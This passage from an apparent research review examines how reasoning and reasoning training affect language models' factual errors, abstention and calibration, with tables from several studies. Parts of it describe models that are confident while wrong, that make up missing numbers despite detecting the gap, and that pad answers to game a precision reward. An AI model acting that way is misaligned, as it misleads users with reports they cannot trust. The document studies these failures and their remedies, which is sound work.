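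The models also gave far more wrong answers when they were not told to answer only if sure. Qwen3-8B then answered more than 90% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 70%. More thinking did not consistently lower these rates for any model tested.

### Thinking does help models recall facts

These flat accuracy curves seem to conflict with *Thinking to Recall*, in which Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helps a model recall facts it otherwise fails to produce. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. With a large $k$, this measures whether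 the model can produce the right answer at all.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B. The gain was no larger on multi-step questions, although there were few of these. Thinking therefore seems to have helped the models find facts more than combine them.

To learn why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This table gives the accuracy of single answers:

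| Condition | SimpleQA (corrected) | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless filler produced most of the gain. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers, whatever their content. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. Writing the filler sentence only once worked less well, which supports their explanation. But on SimpleQA, pass@k improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined steadily as the filler grew to 16,000.

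The content of the reasoning helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. Across both sets of questions, such lists recovered most of the gain in pass@k. They call this effect factual priming.

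Priming depends on the recalled facts being true. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the model's answers were right when every fact it had recalled was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which could explain some of the gap, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

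In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues measured how much thinking helps models recall facts they have stored. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage that broke off just before a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. They then asked four questions about each fact. Two of these reversed the fact's direction, such as by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not reliably produce, against 5–20% of those they had not stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly 26–34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with it. Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, so models probably store a smaller share of the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

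Neither study measures confident errors directly. Pass@100 counts a fact as within reach even if the other 99 answers are confidently wrong, and Calderon and colleagues left abstentions out of their scores. But Zhao and colleagues' revised study compares no thinking with a small amount of thinking, and reports both right and wrong answers. These are the results for SimpleQA, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

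| Model | Right, no thinking | Wrong, no thinking | Right, some thinking | Wrong, some thinking | Accuracy when answering, no thinking | Accuracy when answering, some thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 24.5% | 41.4% | 14.9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 82.4% | 22.1% | 40.6% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 29.1% | 22.4% | 48.1% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 37.5% | 25.9% | 46.3% | 38% | 36% |
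| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 77.1% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 48.6% | 3.4% | 33.1% | 8% | 9% |

With fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning on average, GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and about 40% fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also recalled more, but it answered 70% of the questions, up from 42%, and its answers were hardly more reliable. Qwen3-8B cut its errors by 47 percentage points without getting any more questions right, so its whole improvement came from declining to answer more often.

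The two lines of research are compatible, because the first few hundred tokens of thinking can help a lot, while the next few thousand add little and sometimes do harm. GPT-5 mini's error rate fell from 82% to 41% with low reasoning effort, then rose to about 56% with high effort. The strongest current models always think before answering, so they probably already have most of this gain.

### When the model has nothing to recall

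Some facts left no trace in the model at all. Zhao and colleagues use information theory to show what thinking can do in that case. Let $A$ be the true answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $m$ the number of equally likely answers. However long the model thinks, and however many attempts it combines:

$$P(\text{not right}) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

Here $I(A;\hat{p})$ is the amount of information the model has about the answer. For a birthday it never encountered, $I$ is zero and $m$ is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. (Random guessing fails 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.) The formula counts an abstention as a failure, so it doesn't predict how many confident errors the model will make, which depends on how often it answers.

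Thinking longer has a different effect when the model can look up information. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that require finding obscure documents. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its error rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points.

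Questions about things that don't exist test whether a model answers or abstains when it has nothing to recall and any answer is an invention. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 fictitious ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether these things existed, what they were, and when and where they originated or took place. Their hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model does not abstain.

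gpt-oss-20b did better at medium effort than at low:

| Question about | Terms, low effort | Terms, medium effort | Named things, low effort | Named things, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Meaning | 55% | 41% | 62% | 58% |
| Date | 55% | 31% | 56% | 38% |
| Place | 73% | 44% | 80% | 68% |

On SimpleQA, the same model made many more errors as its effort increased. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues had told it to answer only if sure, so at low effort it declined many questions that it might answer at higher effort. Jung and Gonen's questions mostly presupposed that the thing they asked about existed, and at low effort the model usually accepted this, which left more errors for further reasoning to correct. But the improvement on their questions may be partly an artefact. At medium effort the model often reached its token limit before answering,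 and Jung and Gonen scored only the attempts it finished. If it tended to run out of tokens on the names it was most likely to get wrong, the medium-effort error rates are too low.

The results at both levels of effort also show that the model often had the information it needed. When asked directly, it almost never said that a fictitious term existed, yet even at medium effort it named a place of origin for 44% of them. It could have checked whether a term was real before answering, but more thinking made it do so only some of the time.

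Other questions are unanswerable because they leave out necessary information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, leaving only something like "How much money does she have left?" They let the open reasoning model s1.1 think for between 512 and 4,096 tokens, then forced it to answer. With more thinking, it solved more of the intact problems, but it abstained about as often on the unanswerable versions of one set of school mathematics problems and less often on those of another. A DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

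The models often detected that information was missing. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did, but they frequently made up the missing numbers and gave a definite solution. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards had taught the models to finish with a confident answer. If so, a model that thinks longer could detect that information is missing and still not report it to the user.

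### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Results for their successors are less complete, but also show little benefit from extra reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.2's scores below are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the benchmark that introduced the net score. The error rate is accuracy minus net score, and is approximate because of rounding.

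| Effort | Accuracy | Net score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | about 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | about 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | about 12% |

Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 56% to 57% between high and extra-high effort. It gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. All of these comparisons start at high effort, where most of the 2025 curves had already flattened, so the difference between low and high effort could still be larger.

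*HalluWorld* (2026) covers a wider range of reasoning effort, but its questions are about an artificial grid world rather than the real one. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with no reasoning and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at maximum effort. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

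Extra effort therefore still adds few right answers at the top of the effort range. Zhao and colleagues saw large increases in errors in some models, but Fable 5.2 made slightly fewer errors at maximum effort than at high. A direct repeat would test a current frontier model on obscure facts at each effort level from low to maximum and count its right, wrong and declined answers.

### What switching thinking off leaves in place

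A reasoning model uses the same network when its thinking is switched off, so reasoning training may have made its quick answers better or worse. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model may do better with thinking on simply because it saw more examples of that mode in training.

The measured benefit of thinking depends partly on how well a developer trained the model to work without it. On FRAMES, thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 22% to 47%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 50% to 53%. With thinking off, Claude may also have worked through the steps in its visible answer, since the instructions did not forbid it.

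A habit of guessing would be even harder to detect with these experiments. Suppose rewards for right answers taught a model to guess whenever it was unsure, and it did so equally at every level of effort. Its error rate would then be the same at low and high effort, even if the training had doubled that rate. Detecting the increase requires comparing models before and after they learned to reason.

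## Experiments that change how models are trained to reason

Researchers can measure the effect of reasoning training by comparing a reasoning model with a model built on the same base that never received it. DeepSeek, for instance, built its reasoning model R1 and its ordinary chat model V3 on the same base model. Such pairs usually differ in other parts of their training too, so some researchers train a model themselves and change only the reward. This isolates the cause better but has mostly been done with much smaller models.

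### Reasoning models and their siblings

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of sibling models on six sets of questions that call for long answers, such as requests for a biography. A program called VeriScore split each answer into separate claims and searched Google for evidence on each one. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.

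The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 38.3% precision, against 51.4% for its sibling Qwen-2.5-32B. The reasoning model R1 averaged 44.7%, against 55.0% for V3. Both reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on all six sets. QwQ's answers were less precise but more detailed than its sibling's, with an average of 27.3 supported claims against 21.9. R1's answers contained fewer supported claims than V3's (27.0 against 30.7).

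A reader might still prefer the less accurate answers. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two answers better followed the user's instructions, it chose QwQ's over its counterpart's 68% of the time and R1's over V3's 55% of the time. A developer who set rewards with such a judge could reinforce false claims.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models, including these two, on three tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a common falsehood, HalluQA tests for hallucination in Chinese, and HaluEval-QA tests whether a model can pick the right answer from two. The reasoning models made more errors on all three. Four of the six reasoning models were small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, and some of their scores are suspiciously low. One chose the right answer on HaluEval-QA only 11.6% of the time,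 when random guessing would give 50%, and it may often have failed to give its choice in the required form.

On short factual questions, by contrast, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 gave more correct answers than V3, both on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions.

| Test | What the score counts | V3 | R1 |
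|---|---|---|---|
| Six long-answer sets (Chen and colleagues) | Claims with support | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval-QA (Li and Ng) | Right choices between two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Right answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Right answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |

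These results are compatible. A short question asks for one fact, and a little thinking helps a model recall it. In a long answer, a model can include more or fewer facts, and R1's rewards for mathematics and code did nothing to discourage doubtful claims. Chen and colleagues suspect that this narrow focus on mathematics and code explains the loss of precision.

The studies also measure different things. Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, not errors or abstentions, so R1's higher accuracy on SimpleQA doesn't prove that it made fewer errors. Summaries of this research tend to omit these distinctions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists Yao and colleagues among the studies that consistently find more hallucination in reasoning models.

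### The training recipe matters

Yao and colleagues' main finding is that the effect depends on how developers teach a model to reason. In the full recipe, they first fine-tune it on examples of long reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning. Some developers skip the examples and use reinforcement learning alone. Others use only the examples, usually ones written by a stronger model, which is called distillation. Three models of the same size illustrate the difference:

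| Recipe | Reasoning model | SimpleQA accuracy, before and after | TriviaQA accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |

All four full-recipe models gained accuracy on both tests, by at most five percentage points. All five distilled models lost accuracy on average. Reinforcement learning alone reduced accuracy the most, with MiMo-7B-RL-Zero falling from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

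The order of the stages may not be the cause. Yao and colleagues compared models that others had already released, so they could not control the training. The full-recipe models are mostly companies' flagship products, and DeepSeek, for example, also trained R1 on general questions, whereas research models such as DeepMath-Zero were trained only on mathematics. A broader mix of training could protect factual accuracy whatever the order of the stages. One of the four full-recipe comparisons also compares Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, which tests the effect of thinking, not training.

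Yao and colleagues had another model search wrong answers for two patterns. The first is flaw repetition, in which a model repeats the same faulty idea in different words. It appeared in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. The second is a mismatch between reasoning and answer. For example, one distilled model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz group, then answered "Fred Hager". This pattern appeared in 4.6% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and 1.0% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's.

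The two patterns explain less than a quarter of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers, and some cases of flaw repetition aren't confident errors. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated one version of it until it ran out of space, and never gave an answer.

Li and Ng read 200 of R1's errors on HaluEval-QA, all on questions that V3 had answered correctly. The most common cause was a mistake in the reasoning. The second most common was a final answer that didn't match the reasoning, which was correct. In some other cases, R1 reached the right answer but continued reasoning and switched to a wrong one.

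A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its final answer can come from a superficial habit. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. It often reasoned its way to the right answer but entered a seemingly random number as its final answer. Adding a one-line warning to the instructions raised its accuracy on the other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%, so the original score had understated what the model knew.

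Forgetting is another possible explanation, since training on mathematics might overwrite stored facts. But Yao and colleagues found no simple link between lost accuracy and how much training changed a model's parameters. DeepMath-Zero's parameters changed nearly 300 times less on average than GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA and GLM-4-Z1-32B gained almost three.

### The "hallucination tax"

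In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models themselves on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, which avoided the problem of mismatched sibling models. They instructed the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, and measured how often each did so on unanswerable questions before and after training. Some of these questions were mathematics problems with a necessary detail missing, and others were questions such as where all aliens are located.

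All four models refused less often after training, a loss the researchers call the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any of the three sets, and most refused about 1% or fewer. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a reward.

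They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85% of the unanswerable problems in that set and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, although the training problems were all mathematical. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

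The remedy reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary mathematics. The largest drops were on a set of 40 competition problems, where the four models lost between 3 and 10 percentage points. Faulty training data may explain part of the loss. OpenAI's o3-mini had altered the training problems to make them unanswerable, by removing information or making it vague. When the researchers checked a sample, about 13% were not good unanswerable problems. Training on any that still had a solution would reward a model for refusing a problem it could have solved.

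The 99% refusal rate on factual questions is also hard to interpret, because Shi and colleagues did not test the models on factual questions that have answers. A model that refused every factual question would score 100%. Answering "I don't know" to an answerable problem also counted as a failure in training, so the training taught the models to spot questions without answers, which is a different skill from admitting they don't know an answer that exists, such as a stranger's birthday.

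### Rewarding true statements

Ordinary reasoning training rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize false statements in the reasoning. It can also fail to correct a confident mistake. If all 16 of a model's attempts at a question give the same wrong answer, they all earn the same reward, so every attempt has an advantage of zero and training changes nothing. Li and Ng identify this as one reason why reasoning models hallucinate, though it better explains why errors persist than why they increase.

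Their remedy is to reward each sentence of the reasoning as well:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the $N$ sentences, $z_j$, scores 1 if a supplied Wikipedia passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. If the reasoning behind a right answer has two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted, the reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25. Training also treats the sentences differently, making the contradicted one less probable even if the attempt as a whole is better than average.

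Li and Ng trained three small models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with their passages. Qwen2.5-7B-Base's share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, and its accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. It also became much better at mathematics.

Any reasoning training might have produced part of this gain, since the researchers started with a base model. But when Li and Ng trained the same model on the same data and rewarded only final answers, it did worse on HaluEval-QA, so the sentence rewards helped. Using more than 2,000 factual questions did not improve the HaluEval-QA score further. The method needs a reliable passage for every training question. The scores don't show how often the models abstained.

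Long answers pose another problem, because a model can raise its precision by saying less. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number of those claims that are supported, so the first part measures precision. The second part rewards detail. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and quality count.

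Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 questions, then applied reinforcement learning with another 4,000. VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check an answer, too slow for training, so they built a version that took less than five seconds. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer to the original's.

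| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

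The models in the second and third rows look best on facts, but GPT-4o judged their answers worse than the original model's. They had learned to pad their answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, one model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the quality judgement largely stopped this. Chen and colleagues chose the model in the fourth row, which received no reward for detail, as their main model.

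That model made more supported claims than the original and about half as many unsupported ones, so its precision did not come from shorter answers. The first round of fine-tuning, by contrast, had raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5.

About a third of the final model's claims still lacked support. Different versions of VeriScore provided the reward and the final test, and no human checked the answers. Because the original model did not reason before answering, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from reasoning and how much from the new reward.

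### Rewarding honest confidence

Neither of these methods encourages a model to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues do this by asking it for an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, then rewarding both:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. It is small when confidence is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward that accounts for abstention, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

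Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about somebody's birthday. The average reward for each possible response is:

| Response | Reward for right answers only | TruthRL | Right answers plus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date as certain | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Gives the date with 30% confidence | – | – | 0.09 |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary reward, the model does best by guessing. With TruthRL's it does best by abstaining, and with the Brier score by giving the date and labelling it 30% sure. For that last reward, a right answer earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and a wrong one loses 0.3² = 0.09, so the average is 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. (For "I don't know", the last column assumes an answer certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero.)

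Damani and colleagues prove that a model always earns the most under their reward by stating its true chance of being right, $p$. Its average reward is then $p^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The second result doesn't hold for every scoring rule. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest answer at 30% confidence would earn about −0.31, and the model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. A model trained with the logarithmic score did this almost every time in a simple guessing game designed to bring out the problem, but not on realistic questions.

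The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, the ordinary reward gave 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 3 points. The gap shrank less for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, from 36 points to 23.

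On subjects outside the training data, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 46 points with the ordinary reward and 21 with the new one. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, the model trained with the ordinary reward answered 12.4% of the questions correctly but was almost 100% confident throughout. With the new reward, accuracy was about the same, at 12.1%, and the gap fell from 88 points to 34. Most of the wrong answers now came with lower confidence, but that confidence was still too high. Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

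Damani and colleagues also tested whether the reward or the reasoning was responsible. The reasoning helped a little, but training the model to report doubt honestly helped far more. Their model normally wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence. When they told it to skip this analysis, the gap on HotpotQA rose from 3 points to 9. When they asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to write such an analysis, its gap fell only from 37 points to 34.

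### Rewarding abstention over error

TruthRL trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Suppose 3 of 16 attempts are right, 9 are wrong and 4 say "I don't know". The average reward is (3 − 9)/16, about −0.4, so the abstentions score above average and training makes them more likely. If 9 attempts were right and 3 wrong, the average would be about 0.4, and training would make abstentions less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions that it gets wrong more often than right.

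Wei and colleagues trained models on questions from a benchmark called CRAG, and tested them on it and on three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that gave "I don't know" the same −1 as a wrong answer. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

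| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

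The second row shows the hallucination tax on ordinary factual questions. Without documents, training with the right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention and raised the error rate by 10 points and accuracy by fewer than 5. The model trained with TruthRL gave 43 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the model trained with that reward, and about 6 fewer right ones. Most of its improvement therefore came from abstention, but it abstained selectively. With documents, it also gave more right answers than before training.

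Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, the error rate was 19.4% and accuracy was about 57% when abstentions scored zero. Giving half a point for each abstention lowered the error rate to 15.8% but also lowered accuracy to about 50%. Deducting half a point raised the error rate to 26.9% and increased accuracy by only about one percentage point.

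The method also depends on a good grader. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer was right. When they replaced it with a fixed rule, the model learned to abstain on nearly everything and gave almost no right answers. The rule probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which made answering score worse on average than abstaining.

Wei and colleagues tried three ways of also rewarding the quality of the model's reasoning, and none changed its error rate on CRAG much. One raised the model's reasoning score from 56.6% to 59.1%, but the error rate fell only from 19.4% to 19.1%. The other two did not improve the reasoning score.

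### Larger models

Most of these methods have results only for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Wei and colleagues went further and tried TruthRL on larger models. Its benefit on CRAG shrank with size, mainly because larger models made fewer errors to begin with:

| Model | Wrong before TruthRL | Wrong after TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 19.4% |
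| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Across all four sets of questions, the 70-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. At this size, the model abstained where it would have been wrong, without giving fewer correct answers overall. GPT-5 answered 65% of the same questions correctly and 28% incorrectly. Both models were right about 70% of the time when they answered, so the smaller model matched GPT-5's reliability by answering fewer questions.

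## How well reasoning models judge their own certainty

A model that declines to answer withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. It could instead answer and warn the reader when it is unsure. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes such warnings more accurate.

### Eliciting and scoring confidence

The simplest way to measure how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it for a percentage. Researchers can also look for hedging words such as "probably", but people interpret these differently, so Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked only for numbers in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. Another method is to compare several answers to the same question, as Kalai and colleagues did, but this takes several times as much computation. A model also assigns a probability to every token it might write next, so researchers can read off the probability it gave to its answer. Companies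 generally hide these token probabilities for their best reasoning models, so most studies rely on stated percentages.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

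Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right. The gap in that bin is 30 percentage points, which is also the calibration error if the model gives no other answers. If it also gives thirty answers at 70% confidence and 21 are right, that bin has no gap, and the overall error falls to 10/40 × 30 = 7.5 points.

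A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gets six of ten answers right and gives 60% confidence for each, its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't use the confidence to tell which answers are wrong. If it instead gives 90% for the right answers and 10% for the wrong ones, its calibration error is 10 points, yet the reader can separate them perfectly.

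Two other measures take discrimination into account. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 50% for the model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and 100% for the model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used as a training reward, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.24 for the first model, 0.01 for the second, and 0.33 for the original model, which assigns 90% to every answer.

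### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same bases, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models reasoned step by step, then chose one of ten confidence levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". These are the results for three pairs on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, with the ordinary model first:

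| Questions | Models | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8% → 72.7% | 12.9 → 4.2 | 76.9% → 78.2% |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4-32B → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 81.4% → 82.4% | 8.4 → 2.9 | 67.5% → 77.7% |
| TriviaQA | EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5% → 68.7% | 13.0 → 10.4 | 74.9% → 76.3% |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.7% → 49.1% | 29.7 → 19.5 | 72.0% → 74.9% |
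| NonambigQA | GLM-4-32B → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 64.0% → 57.0% | 24.6 → 20.9 | 64.3% → 72.1% |
| NonambigQA | EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 51.1% → 45.2% | 30.2 → 28.8 | 72.1% → 74.3% |

Calibration improved even where accuracy fell, so it was not a by-product of knowing more. Across these and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The paper prints identical scores for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which is probably a copying error. Leaving one of them out would still leave at least 27 of 30.)

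The researchers also interrupted each model at every tenth of its reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The answers changed little, but the reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as they reasoned. On one question, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the right answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. The ordinary models also wrote out their steps, but their calibration did not consistently improve.

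To learn which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed some of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's text and asked it again:

| Reasoning the model could see | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.2 | 19.5 | 78.2% | 74.9% |
| Without its assessment of its own confidence | 6.3 | 18.7 | 76.3% | 71.8% |
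| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 10.9 | 26.2 | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 16.1 | 34.1 | 73.4% | 72.8% |
| None | 15.0 | 35.9 | 68.9% | 61.8% |

The model was about as badly calibrated when its reasoning went straight to the answer as when it didn't reason. Thinking explicitly about its confidence helped little, as Damani and colleagues also found. Without the hedging phrases, the model became overconfident, but its stated confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then stated a confidence of 95% or 65% for almost every answer, and the answers at 95% were generally right.

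Ordinary models also improved when the researchers showed them three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4-32B's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 points to 2.9. The benefit therefore seems to come from weighing alternatives, which doesn't require reasoning training.

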